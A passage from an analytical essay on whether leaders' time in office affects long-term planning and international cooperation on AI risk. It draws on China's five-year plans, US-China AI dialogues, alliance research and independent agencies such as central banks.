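In September 2020 Xi also told the United Nations that China would aim to have its carbon emissions peak before 2030 and to reach carbon neutrality, meaning no net emissions, before 2060. This goal fits the claim that indefinite rule lengthens planning better than Xi's other goals do, since cutting emissions costs money long before it limits climate damage. But Xi would be 107 in 2060, and Britain and the European Union had already adopted similar targets for 2050 under leaders who change every few years.

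The other goals are weak evidence of patience about danger, no matter how early leaders set them. Jiang gave up nothing in 1997 by making a promise about 2049, and economic growth brings benefits every year until then.

#### Making and enforcing a five-year plan

China's five-year plans turn its distant goals into nearer ones. The Politburo works out the main proposals, the Central Committee reviews them at a closed meeting in the autumn, and the legislature approves the finished plan the following March. Ministries and provinces then write their own plans. Some national targets are binding and others are only "expected". *Authoritarian Environmentalism Undermined* (Eaton and Kostka, 2014) describes this distinction in the plans for 2006–2010 and 2011–2015. Superiors score local officials partly on economic, social and environmental targets, and the scores affect bonuses and promotions. This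 system was already in place years before the legislature removed the term limit.

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its AI plan in July 2017. The plan called for China to match the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The government relied more on encouragement than on binding targets. The science ministry chose companies such as Baidu and Alibaba to build shared platforms, and many provinces published AI plans and set up funds. In August 2025 the State Council added targets for the use of AI devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Since 2018, officials have thus mostly set AI targets for 2030 or earlier.

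#### The plan for 2026–2030

The current plan is the second since the amendment and, like its predecessors, covers five years. Before the Central Committee discussed it, *Roiled by purges and buffeted by US frictions, China’s leadership meets* (McCarthy, 2025) reported that it was likely to emphasise economic security and technologies such as AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. The plan for 2021–2025 already covered semiconductors, AI and biotechnology, and many observers expected Xi to make only limited adjustments. In its communiqué of October 2026, translated in 24 Chasa's *20-ият ЦК на ККП публикува официалното си комюнике от Петия пленум* (2026), the committee declared the old plan fulfilled and the new one off to a successful start.

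Indefinite rule doesn't seem to have lengthened China's formal plans, but it may have made them steadier. Under the old customs, Xi would have handed the 2021–2025 plan to a successor in its second year. Instead, he was still in power when it ended. Officials who expected him to stay had less reason to stall until a new leader changed the priorities.

Longer tenure should also help leaders carry out reforms that cause hardship before they bring benefits. According to the Congressional Research Service, some American observers hoped in 2018 that Xi would feel freer to make such reforms. Xi did accept some early hardship in 2020, when his government restricted borrowing by heavily indebted property developers, which contributed to a long housing slump. Yet McCarthy found that China in 2025 still had weak consumer demand, falling prices and factories that made more than they could sell. The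 record does not show whether having more time led Xi to tackle these problems sooner or to put them off because no deadline was approaching.

A government's goals matter as much for catastrophic AI risk as how far ahead it plans. A target of leading the world in AI by 2030 encourages speed. An official who takes that target seriously would see a four-year pause as a failure, even if the leader who set the target expected to rule for another twenty years.

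### Officials who move every few years

Local officials' time horizons matter as well as Xi's, because local officials carry out most national policy. Eaton and Kostka examined the careers of 898 municipal party secretaries, the most powerful officials in their cities, who took up their posts between 1993 and 2011. They stayed for 3.8 years on average, and only a quarter stayed for at least five years, the length of one five-year plan. The average posting shortened from 4.2 years in the 1990s to 3.3 years between 2002 and 2011.

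The party deliberately rotates officials. Central leaders fear that an official who develops local ties will side with local interests, and each new official can report what his predecessor was hiding. Policy documents also describe rotation as training and as a way to send able people to poor regions.

Eaton and Kostka conducted 89 interviews, mostly with officials, in three provinces between 2010 and 2012 to find out how short terms in office affect environmental policy. A sewage plant may show results within three years, about as long as a party secretary can expect to stay. Cutting greenhouse gases takes much longer, and the results are hard to see. Moving a city away from coal eliminates jobs immediately, and the official who does it can't be sure that the new industries will survive. Officials under pressure to earn promotion therefore favoured quick, visible projects.

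Datong, a coal city in northern Shanxi, is an extreme case of the problem. Its leaders before 2008 stayed for 2.9 years on average. A city official told Eaton and Kostka that these leaders used the post to get promoted, taking bribes from coal bosses and passing some of the money to their superiors. By 2008 the city was running out of coal, had no strategy for replacing it, and had not carried out national guidelines on restructuring its mines. Eaton and Kostka compare these leaders to Olson's roving bandits.

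But Geng Yanbo, the mayor who tried to change Datong, also came to the city through rotation. He arrived in 2008 after building up tourism in other Shanxi cities, and his record helped him persuade colleagues to try the same in Datong. Elsewhere, officials used contacts from earlier jobs to get departments to cooperate or to win money from Beijing. For example, an environmental official who had once worked in the coal bureau knew the mine owners he had to regulate.

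Short postings seem to make some kinds of policy easier to carry out. Eaton and Kostka cite Huang's earlier finding that officials with short tenures were more likely to comply when Beijing told them to cut investment to control inflation. By analogy, Beijing might find it fairly easy to make rotating officials halt data centre construction, since a halt is quick and a superior can check it. Getting them to build up a team of skilled inspectors over ten years would be harder.

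Unlike Olson's bandits, these officials remain in the party after they move, so it could promote or punish them years later for what they left behind. In practice, superiors can't easily tell which of several past leaders caused a polluted river or a bankrupt city.

How strongly officials respond to the prospect of promotion is also uncertain. *Authoritarian Environmentalism Undermined* relies mainly on interviews, and interviewees may describe their rivals' motives unkindly. *Does performance competition impact China’s leadership behaviour* tested directly whether competition for promotion changes how hard local leaders work, and found no significant effect. If that is right, longer postings alone might not make officials plan further ahead.

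Tighter control from Beijing is not a reliable remedy either. *Central–Local Relations*, the introduction to a collection of studies, reports that stronger links between the environment ministry and local enforcement agencies made it harder to falsify information, but that recentralisation did not always improve environmental governance.

#### Purges and the horizons of senior officials

Eaton and Kostka's data end in 2011, before Xi took power, and senior officials have faced a different source of insecurity under him. EFE cites a count in which 35 full members of the Central Committee chosen in 2022 had come under investigation or lost their seats in the legislature by October 2026. That is about one in six over four years, or roughly 5% a year. The risk has been far higher on the Central Military Commission, where only one of Xi's six colleagues from 2022 remains, a yearly hazard of about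 36%. Six people are too few for a reliable estimate, but at that rate a general could expect less than three more years in his post.

A leader can therefore become more secure while his subordinates become less secure. An official who fears a purge has good reason to please Xi this year and little reason to use his political influence on a danger that may arrive in ten years. He may also hesitate to report bad news. EFE also cites Jonathan Czin and Allie Matthias of the Brookings Institution, who warn that the purges could leave Xi more isolated.

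In a speech published in October 2026, Xi complained that officials fail to apply some of his directives and misapply others, and he criticised those who proclaim loyalty while doing as they please. That month's communiqué mentions a training campaign on the "correct" view of political achievements, which suggests that the leadership still sees a problem with how officials seek credit. After fourteen years under Xi, city officials evidently still don't always carry out Beijing's plans as intended.

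### The end of zero-Covid

From 2020 to late 2022, China tried to stamp out every outbreak of Covid-19 with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. Even a leader with a short time horizon could have accepted the enormous economic and social disruption this caused, because most of the deaths the policy was meant to prevent would have come within weeks or months. The policy is therefore not clear evidence of patience.

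Xi defended zero-Covid in October 2022, at the congress that gave him a third term. Protests spread through several cities in late November, and on 7 December the government dropped most of the restrictions. Winter was starting, and only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster. The authorities reported nearly 60,000 hospital deaths over the next five weeks, and several outside estimates of total deaths exceed a million.

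China's Covid restrictions gave the government almost three years to prepare, but if nobody uses a pause to prepare, it only postpones the danger. Xi was more secure in October 2022 than any Chinese leader had been for decades, yet his government had not finished vaccinating the elderly, which was an obvious way to prepare.

Xi Jinping's security in office didn't prevent the sudden reversal of the zero-Covid policy. The reversal came amid protests, exhausted local government finances and a variant that spread too fast to contain. It isn't possible to say which of these pressures was decisive, or whether a government facing a leadership change would have handled the exit better. American and European governments with short-term leaders also had failures in the pandemic, so the episode is little evidence about which system copes better on average. It is evidence against the idea that a leader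 who can stay indefinitely will reliably prepare for what comes next.

### Plans without a successor

A plan for 2035 depends on whoever governs China that year, when Xi will be 82. He would be 96 in 2049, so even if he rules for life, he will probably leave the later goals to a successor, and no one knows who that will be.

The Congressional Research Service noted in 2018 that many analysts feared a future succession crisis. At the press conference after the vote, the official quoted by Xinhua called such fears unfounded and said the party had learned how to arrange orderly transitions. But the successful transitions of 2002 and 2012 had a set date for the leader's departure and, in Xi's case, a successor who was already being prepared. Xi joined the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body, in 2007 at the age of 54, five years before he took over. Most of its current members are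 in their sixties, according to the Deccan Herald, and some specialists expect his successor to be someone born in the 1970s who now holds a provincial or junior central post.

Neil Thomas of the Asia Society Policy Institute describes a dilemma that Olson would have recognised. Naming an heir would create a rival centre of power, but if Xi doesn't name one, he risks a struggle that could undo his work. Each year he waits, it becomes harder to find somebody young enough to rule for decades and experienced enough to command respect. Xi has said that the Soviet party made a fatal mistake in choosing Mikhail Gorbachev, so he knows that a successor can reverse what earlier leaders did.

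The risk of an unprepared successor could outweigh the benefit of continuity, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose that under the old customs there is one handover every ten years, with a 10% chance that the new leader abandons a given plan. The plan then has a 90% chance of lasting the decade. Now suppose that the leader stays indefinitely, with a 5% chance each year of dying or losing power, and that an unprepared successor would abandon the plan half the time. The leader has a 40% chance of leaving within ten years, so the plan has only an 80% chance of lasting. Indefinite rule would protect the plan better only if an unprepared successor had less than about a 25% chance of abandoning it.

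Instability from a contested succession could help or harm AI safety, depending on whether it interrupted a reckless AI race or careful regulation. The contenders might also see control of powerful AI as a way to win, which would give them a reason to hurry.

### What investors made of the amendment

Two event studies use the 2018 change itself, comparing how share prices moved around a date with how they would normally have moved. Yan and Liu (2020), in *Constitutional Amendment and Stock Prices*, found that Chinese share prices rose, and they attribute this to lower political uncertainty. State-owned companies gained broadly, especially those controlled by the central government, and state companies that spent heavily on research gained more. Private companies in industries with high growth potential did relatively badly. Conventional fixed investment made no difference.

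The gains for research-heavy state companies fit the idea that investors expected the government to back technology for longer. But in the same vote, the legislature also wrote the party's leadership into the first article of the constitution and created the anti-corruption commission, among other changes. Investors may instead have expected more favours for state companies, whoever was in charge.

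*Information asymmetry, east–west cultural differences, and divergence in investor reactions* (Lee, Walker and colleagues, 2022) compared 135 Chinese companies listed in the United States with 135 similar ones listed in China. On the day of the announcement, the American-listed companies' returns were 1.4 percentage points lower than those of the Chinese-listed ones, after adjusting for the gap between them in the preceding weeks. The difference was 1.8 points among companies without political connections and about half a point among connected companies, though the latter could be due to chance. The overall gap in cumulative returns from the announcement onward was still there after seven trading days.

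Share prices in China barely moved in this study. That doesn't necessarily contradict Yan and Liu, since companies that resemble American-listed ones may not be typical of the Chinese market. Lee and colleagues also found almost no pessimism about the amendment on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, and a great deal on Twitter, though censorship could explain much of that difference. Investors in the two countries read the amendment differently, and we can't tell from their trades who was right. President Trump's announcement of steel and aluminium tariffs on 1 March, only days after China announced the amendment, may have affected later prices, but it can't explain the fall on the first day.

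Share prices reflect expected profits. A company's shares could rise because investors expected looser safety rules or because they expected steady government, and neither study separates these two explanations.

### One country without a comparison

To measure how the amendment changed Chinese policy, researchers would need to know what would have happened without it. They sometimes estimate this by combining other countries into a composite that followed the same path beforehand, but no combination resembles China closely enough to be convincing. Since 2018, China has also faced a trade war, a pandemic, a property slump and American controls on the export of advanced chips, any of which could have changed how it plans. The chip controls alone could explain why its leaders treat technological self-reliance as more urgent.

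China's goals of 1982 and 1997 show that a government can set targets decades ahead without a leader who expects to rule for decades. The exit from zero-Covid shows that a leader with no fixed departure date can be badly prepared for a foreseeable danger. These examples can refute claims that allow no exceptions, but they don't show how often either outcome occurs, or whether Xi would have been more or less careful if he had expected to retire in 2022.

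Outsiders also can't observe the reasoning behind China's decisions. *How China's Oct 26 to 29 Communist Party plenum works* (2026) explains that Central Committee members traditionally stay inside the venue until the meeting ends, and that the official account almost never mentions disagreement. If somebody at those meetings had argued for slowing AI development, and Xi had refused because he wanted results while still in power, the published plan would look the same.

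## The record of international commitments when leaders change

A Chinese plan for 2035 depends on who governs China, but an agreement between the United States and China to limit dangerous AI would depend on who governs both countries, since either could break it. No court or police force can make a great power keep its promises, so each leader has to find the agreement worth keeping and believe that the other side will keep it too.

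### Why both leaders' tenure matters

Suppose two leaders each decide every year whether to hold back AI development or race ahead. If both hold back, each gets 3 that year, and if both race, each gets 2. A leader who races while the other holds back gets 5, and the other gets 0. In any single year, racing pays better whatever the other leader does. But if each will race for good once the other has cheated, cheating brings 5 this year and 2 in every later year, instead of 3 every year. Let *b* again be a leader's discount factor multiplied by his chance of staying in office for another year. He keeps the agreement if

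3/(1 − *b*) ≥ 5 + 2*b*/(1 − *b*),

which simplifies to *b* ≥ 2/3. A leader with no impatience of his own therefore keeps his word if he expects at least three more years in office.

That assumes the other country's next leader would keep the agreement too. If every new leader pulled out on taking office, the benefits would last only while both original leaders stayed in power. Each would then have to multiply his own chance of staying by the other's. The table gives the resulting weight on next year for whichever leader has less reason to keep the agreement. That weight has to be at least 0.67.

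| Yearly chance of losing office in the two countries | New leaders keep the agreement | New leaders always leave it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 5% and 25% | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 25% and 25% | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Two insecure leaders can cooperate only if they trust each other's successors. When only one leader is insecure, the agreement barely holds, and only if his successor would announce a withdrawal. If the secure leader expected the successor to start racing secretly, he would cheat first to avoid a year of holding back alone. A treaty that requires notice of withdrawal can therefore help even if it can't stop anyone from leaving.

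Cheating on AI may also be hard to detect. If it took three years to discover, a leader would need nearly eight more years in office to have an incentive to keep his word, even if he trusted the other country's successors. Raising the one-year gain from cheating from 5 to 10 has about the same effect. If racing let one country dominate the other permanently, the loser could not retaliate, so no leader's time horizon would be long enough to deter cheating.

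A known departure date also makes restraint harder to sustain. A leader who cares only about his time in office has no later reward to lose in his last year, so he races, and his rival foresees this and races too. Holding back the year before therefore brings no reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Leaders can avoid this outcome if they care what happens after they leave, or if their rivals expect the next leader to continue the agreement.

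### Holding out for better terms

Governments that expect to deal with each other for a long time can also find it harder to reach an agreement, as the political scientist James Fearon described in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). The longer they expect an agreement to last, the more its terms matter, and the more reason each side has to hold out for better ones.

Suppose a leader's payoff is 2.8 a year under one version of the agreement and 3.2 under another, and his rival's payoffs are the other way round. He can accept 2.8 now or hold out for a year, during which both countries race and each leader gets 2. If he holds out, he loses 0.8 this year, but if his rival then gives in, he gains 0.4 in every later year he is in office. A leader with a 5% yearly chance of losing office will hold out if he thinks the chance of his rival giving in is above about 11%.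 For a leader with a 25% yearly chance of losing office, the threshold is about 67%. Two secure leaders could therefore race for years over which version to adopt, even though both would have kept to either one.

Fearon illustrated his argument mainly with trade and arms negotiations and did not test it statistically. Still, the argument suggests that a leader about to retire could negotiate an AI agreement quickly but have trouble guaranteeing that it will be kept.

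### Alliances after a change of leader

Researchers have the most data on military alliances, because governments write them down and often keep them for decades. In *Democratic states and commitment in international relations*, Gaubatz (1996) examined an old worry that democracies can't sustain commitments because their voters change their minds. He found that alliances between democracies last longer than alliances involving autocracies. But allies may also stay together because they share an enemy, as NATO's members did during the Cold War.

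*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) examines what happens to alliances when a new leader depends on different domestic groups from his predecessor, for example when a party backed by trade unions replaces one backed by business. Such changes made autocracies more likely to break their alliances but made no clear difference in democracies. How often leaders change is therefore a poor guide to whether a country will keep its word. An orderly handover within the Chinese Communist Party might leave the leader's supporters much the same, and so endanger an agreement less than a coup or a victory by a rival faction would.

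*Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* argues that an alliance's length is a poor measure of its members' reliability. Governments form alliances when their word alone might not be enough, so a lasting alliance may only show that they needed a formal promise. The study instead measured whether allies intervened in wars, and found democracies less dependable. It attributes this to regular changes of government and to organised interest groups that influence policy while most voters pay little attention. Both especially weaken a democracy's informal promises, so democracies gain the most from making their promises formal.

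In earlier research, Leeds found nearly the opposite about wartime. Allies broke their commitments about a quarter of the time, and autocracies and major powers were more likely than others to do so. The disagreement may come partly from differences in what governments promised. Alliances among democracies more often require members only to consult each other, and their defence pacts more often limit when members must fight, which makes these promises easier to keep.

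Alliance members also usually want the same outcome, such as deterring a common enemy. An AI agreement between rivals would be harder to sustain, because each would gain by breaking it while the other complied.

### When a new leader repairs relations

Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith argue in *Punishing the Prince* (2008) that governments often punish the leader who broke an agreement instead of the leader's country. These governments refuse to cooperate with that leader but will resume cooperation with a successor. Citizens then have a reason to remove a leader who cheats, because doing so restores trade and credit. A leader's promises are therefore more credible when voters can easily remove that leader.

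In the example above, a leader with a 40% yearly chance of losing office would cheat, since cheating is worth 8 to him and keeping the agreement is worth 7.5. If cheating angered voters enough to raise that chance to 50%, cheating would be worth only 7, and he would keep the agreement. An autocrat whom nobody can remove doesn't face this penalty, and if he cheats, relations may stay bad as long as he rules.

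McGillivray and Smith found that a change of leader disrupts trade more in autocracies than in democracies, and Leeds and colleagues found the same pattern in alliances. They disagree about whether the disruption is necessarily bad. Leeds and colleagues measured broken promises, while McGillivray and Smith also expect a new leader to end a predecessor's quarrels. A new leader may do both. With AI, however, a new leader's change of policy would come too late if the previous leader had already built a system that nobody could control.

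### Agreements that new presidents abandoned

The United States has joined and left the Paris Agreement on climate change twice. Obama joined in 2016 without asking the Senate to approve it. Trump announced in 2017 that he would leave, but the agreement's notice rules delayed the exit until 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. Biden rejoined the following February, so the country was out for less than four months. Other governments readmitted it without a penalty, as McGillivray and Smith would predict. Trump gave notice again when he returned to office, and the second withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

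The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 was harder to repair. Iran agreed to limit uranium enrichment and accept inspections in return for sanctions relief. During the negotiations, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could undo the deal at once. They pointed out that Obama would leave office in January 2017, while many senators might stay for decades. Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. About a year later, Iran began exceeding the limits.

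Biden wanted to restore the nuclear deal with Iran but could not. Iranian negotiators asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again, which Biden could not legally give. By then Iran had also installed better centrifuges and had little wish to give them up. Iran was treating the broken promise as evidence that the United States, not just Trump, was unreliable. This counts against the idea that partners forgive a country once the leader who broke a commitment has gone, although Biden also kept many of Trump's sanctions in place during the talks.

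American AI policy changed just as abruptly. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training the most powerful models to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Neither issuing nor revoking the order required a vote in Congress. The order was domestic policy and promised nothing to other governments, but if China had slowed its own AI work in exchange for those rules, it would have lost what it had bargained for.

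### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Peru on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump won the presidential election and about nine weeks before Biden left office. They affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Harstad and Kessler's model predicts that leaders in Biden's position will want to bind their successors, but the affirmation was only a statement, which neither country ratified and nobody could enforce.

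Trump and Xi took up the same subject in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement covers far more than nuclear weapons, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes in comparing it with the 2024 statement.

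However, the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). Centrum.cz reports that China's account of the meeting called for keeping AI under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems. The outlet also asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

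On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought." They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but did not mention AI (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

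The principle that Biden and Xi stated has therefore survived the change of president, at least in Bessent's account, but no new written statement has followed theirs. The promise was also easy to keep, because neither leader has much to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war on its own. Promising to stop training more powerful models would mean giving up much more, so the survival of the nuclear principle is little evidence of whether a new president would honour that promise.

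### The US–China dialogue on AI

The Biden administration held only one round of official AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks on AI safety when they met in Beijing in May 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Officials held the first session in September during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

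Later that month, the White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). CBS News reported that the two presidents also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). China's foreign ministry said it was willing to keep talking (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

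On 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that the next session would be on 27 November.

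By December, however, it was unclear what had become of the dialogue or the incident channel. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. It also quotes Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, as saying that the two countries still need to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents they must report. Without that agreement, either government could hide a serious failure and claim it had kept its promise.

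Trump and Xi were in office throughout, so a change of leader can't explain the slow progress. Rivalry is a more likely explanation. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Trump administration tightened restrictions on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China threatened countermeasures. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reported that the administration warned American firms on 30 November about the risks of operating in China, and that the Chinese government accused it of "smearing" the country's business environment. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December.

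Trump and Xi both describe their relationship as partly personal. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge," according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump's term ends in January 2029. If China's cooperation depends on its trust in him, the next president will have to earn that trust again. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents.

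The two countries' navies already have an institution of this kind. They met in Shanghai in November 2026 to review rules for avoiding accidents at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The talks are held under a 1998 agreement, which has outlasted five changes of American president and two of Chinese leader. China cancelled some of the talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed in 2024. Biden and Xi were in power throughout that break, so in this case a dispute disrupted the talks more than any change of leader did. The talks constrain each country much less than a limit on AI would.

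### Rulers who can reverse themselves and presidents bound by treaties

Unlike any American president, Xi can make promises that he may still be in office to keep in ten years, but nobody in China can compel him to keep them. He and Putin have each reversed course while still in office. Standing beside Obama in 2015, Xi said that China did not intend to militarise the disputed Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. China later put missiles there, which it describes as defensive. Putin agreed in 2021 to extend New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, then suspended Russia's participation two years later. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no agreed replacement (Hilotin 2026, *'No winners in nuclear war'*).

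American presidents can also leave treaties, even those that the Senate has approved by the required two-thirds majority. George W. Bush withdrew from a 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and Trump from a 1987 treaty banning medium-range missiles. But the first had lasted nearly thirty years, through six changes of president, and the second more than thirty years, through five. Obama never put the Iran deal or the Paris Agreement to a Senate vote as treaties, and Trump, the next president, withdrew from both. Ratification may not be the only reason the two treaties lasted longer, because a treaty that wins two-thirds of the Senate usually has support from both parties already.

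A hypothetical example shows when a president's promise is more likely to last than a secure ruler's. Suppose a ruler is certain to stay in power but has a 5% chance each year of changing his mind. His promise has a 60% chance of lasting ten years. If an American treaty passes through two handovers in that time, and each new president has a 20% chance of abandoning it, it has a 64% chance of lasting. If the promise is only an executive agreement, and each new president has a 50% chance of abandoning it, its chance falls to 25%. A term-limited president bound by a treaty can therefore be about as credible as a secure ruler, but the same president acting alone is much less credible. Trump must leave office, Xi can change his mind, and no treaty binds either of them to their unwritten understanding on military AI.

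Some treaties expose leaders to personal prosecution. *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court* (2010) argues that governments join the court, which tries people for war crimes and other atrocities, partly to constrain themselves. President Rodrigo Duterte withdrew the Philippines from the court in 2019, but it kept jurisdiction over crimes committed while the country was a member. In March 2025, under his successor, Philippine police arrested him and sent him to The Hague. The change of leader helped to enforce a commitment that Duterte had tried to escape. A similar rule for AI could hold leaders accountable for secret violations after they leave office, though it would deter a ruler for life much less. The United States, China and Russia have never joined the court, and in Shenzhen their presidents jointly warned it not to abuse its jurisdiction.

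## Agencies, commissions and binding plans meant to outlast leaders

A government can try to bind its successors by writing a plan into law or by giving decisions to officials whom the next leader cannot easily overrule. An insulated agency is a public body whose heads the current leader cannot easily dismiss or direct. If such an agency controlled AI safety, precautions might survive several changes of leader, whatever each leader's time horizon.

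### Why good plans come undone

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explained why even a government with the right goals may do better when it is bound by rules. In one of their examples, it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain. If people build there anyway, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build, and the government has to pay for the protection. A law against building would have avoided this expense.

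This is the same time inconsistency that makes an autocrat's promises to property owners unreliable. The scientific background to the Nobel Prize (2004), which the two economists shared, describes the problem as fundamental to many policy decisions.

Their main example is inflation. In their model,

unemployment = natural rate + *λ* × (expected inflation − actual inflation),

where *λ* is positive, so inflation lowers unemployment only when it is higher than people expected. Suppose the natural rate is 5% and *λ* is one-half. The government wants to keep 16 × unemployment + inflation² as low as possible. If people expect no inflation, the government can choose 4% inflation, which cuts unemployment to 3% and the total from 80 to 64. But people know this and expect 4%, so unemployment stays at 5% and the total is 96. Cutting inflation to zero at that point would surprise them the other way,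 pushing unemployment to 7% and the total to 112. The government therefore carries on with 4% inflation and gets nothing for it. A binding rule of zero inflation would have kept the total at 80.

Kydland and Prescott stress that the government in their model is not short-sighted, since it considers how each decision affects the entire future. Abolishing term limits would therefore not remove the problem, although a ruler who expected to stay for decades would gain more from a reputation for keeping his word.

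AI regulation could face the same difficulty. Suppose a government says it will switch off any AI system that fails a safety test. By the time one fails, hospitals and banks depend on it. Switching it off would do 50 units of harm and leaving it on would do an expected 30, so the government leaves it on. A company that foresees this has reason to get its system into hospitals before anyone tests it. Forbidding deployment before the test would work like the ban on building in the flood plain.

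Delegating a decision to an official with a clear duty and a secure job might help with both time inconsistency and a politician's short tenure. But officials also have limited terms, and they won't necessarily care more than a politician about what happens after they leave.

### Central banks

The economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that governments hand monetary policy to someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the example above, a central banker who gave unemployment a weight of 8 instead of 16 would choose 2% inflation instead of 4%. Unemployment would still be 5%, so everyone would be better off by the government's own measure. But such a banker would also do less to help when a recession unexpectedly raised unemployment.

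Many countries have since made their central banks more independent. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation. It averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, whose banks were the most independent, and more than 7% in Italy, New Zealand and Spain. Economic growth was no slower in countries with more independent banks.

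It isn't clear how much of the difference independence caused. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of the 1920s and might have voted for low inflation whatever their central bank's legal status. Adam Posen argued that financial firms, which lose from inflation, lobby for both low inflation and an independent central bank to deliver it. In poorer countries in the 1970s and 1980s, a central bank's legal independence predicted inflation poorly. Frequent replacement of its governor was a better predictor, though governments may also dismiss governors because inflation is already out of control.

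Turkey shows that a law may do little to protect a central bank from a determined leader. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who has led the country since 2003, dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. He wanted lower interest rates and believed, contrary to most economists, that high rates cause inflation. Nearly two decades in power had not made him patient about inflation, which passed 80% in 2022. Energy prices and a falling currency also contributed to the rise.

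The public can also check a central bank's performance more easily than it could check an AI safety agency's, because statisticians publish the inflation rate every month. An agency that prevented a catastrophe would have no comparable evidence of its success, and its opponents could say that the danger had never existed.

### What it costs to undo a device

A leader will break a predecessor's plan if he gains more than he loses by breaking it. Suppose each new leader's gain from scrapping an AI safety rule is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 10. If he loses only 1 by scrapping it, because it takes just a signature, there is a 10% chance he keeps it. If he loses 5, perhaps because he needs a vote in parliament, the chance is 50%, and if he loses 9, it is 90%. The rule's chance of surviving three changes of leader is about 0.1% with a loss of 1, 12.5% with a loss of 5 and 73% with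 a loss of 9.

The table compares some existing devices in this way.

| Device | What it binds | Who can undo it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Central Bank's independence | Interest rates in the euro area | All EU member states | A treaty change that every state ratifies |
| EU's seven-year budget | Yearly spending limits | All national governments, with the European Parliament | A unanimous vote of governments |
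| Federal Reserve's independence | US interest rates | Congress | A new law |
| UK carbon budgets | Britain's total emissions | Parliament | An ordinary majority |
| Commissioner for future generations in Wales | How public bodies make decisions | The Welsh parliament | An ordinary majority |
| China's five-year plan | Officials' targets | The party leadership | An internal decision |

Making rules hard to undo protects bad rules as well as good ones. If an early AI safety law required the wrong tests, a unanimity requirement for changing the law would keep those tests in force. Governments can reduce this risk by fixing the goal in law and letting experts revise the methods.

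### Climate targets in Britain

Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 takes roughly this approach. Its target for 2050 was originally an 80% cut in greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 levels and has been net zero since 2019. Governments must also set carbon budgets, which limit total emissions over successive five-year periods, about twelve years before each period starts. A prime minister therefore usually sets a budget that a successor will have to meet. The independent Climate Change Committee recommends the budgets and reports to Parliament on progress every year, and the government has to reply.

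The committee can't make the government do anything, but courts can enforce some of the Act's duties. The High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's plans for meeting its carbon budgets were unlawful. Both times ministers had to produce a new plan, but the judges did not order any particular cut in emissions.

Britain met its first three carbon budgets, which covered 2008 to 2022, but the Climate Change Act was not the only reason. The financial crisis and the pandemic both cut emissions, and a carbon tax helped drive coal out of the power supply. In 2024 the Climate Change Committee warned that credible plans covered only about a third of the cuts needed for Britain's 2030 target.

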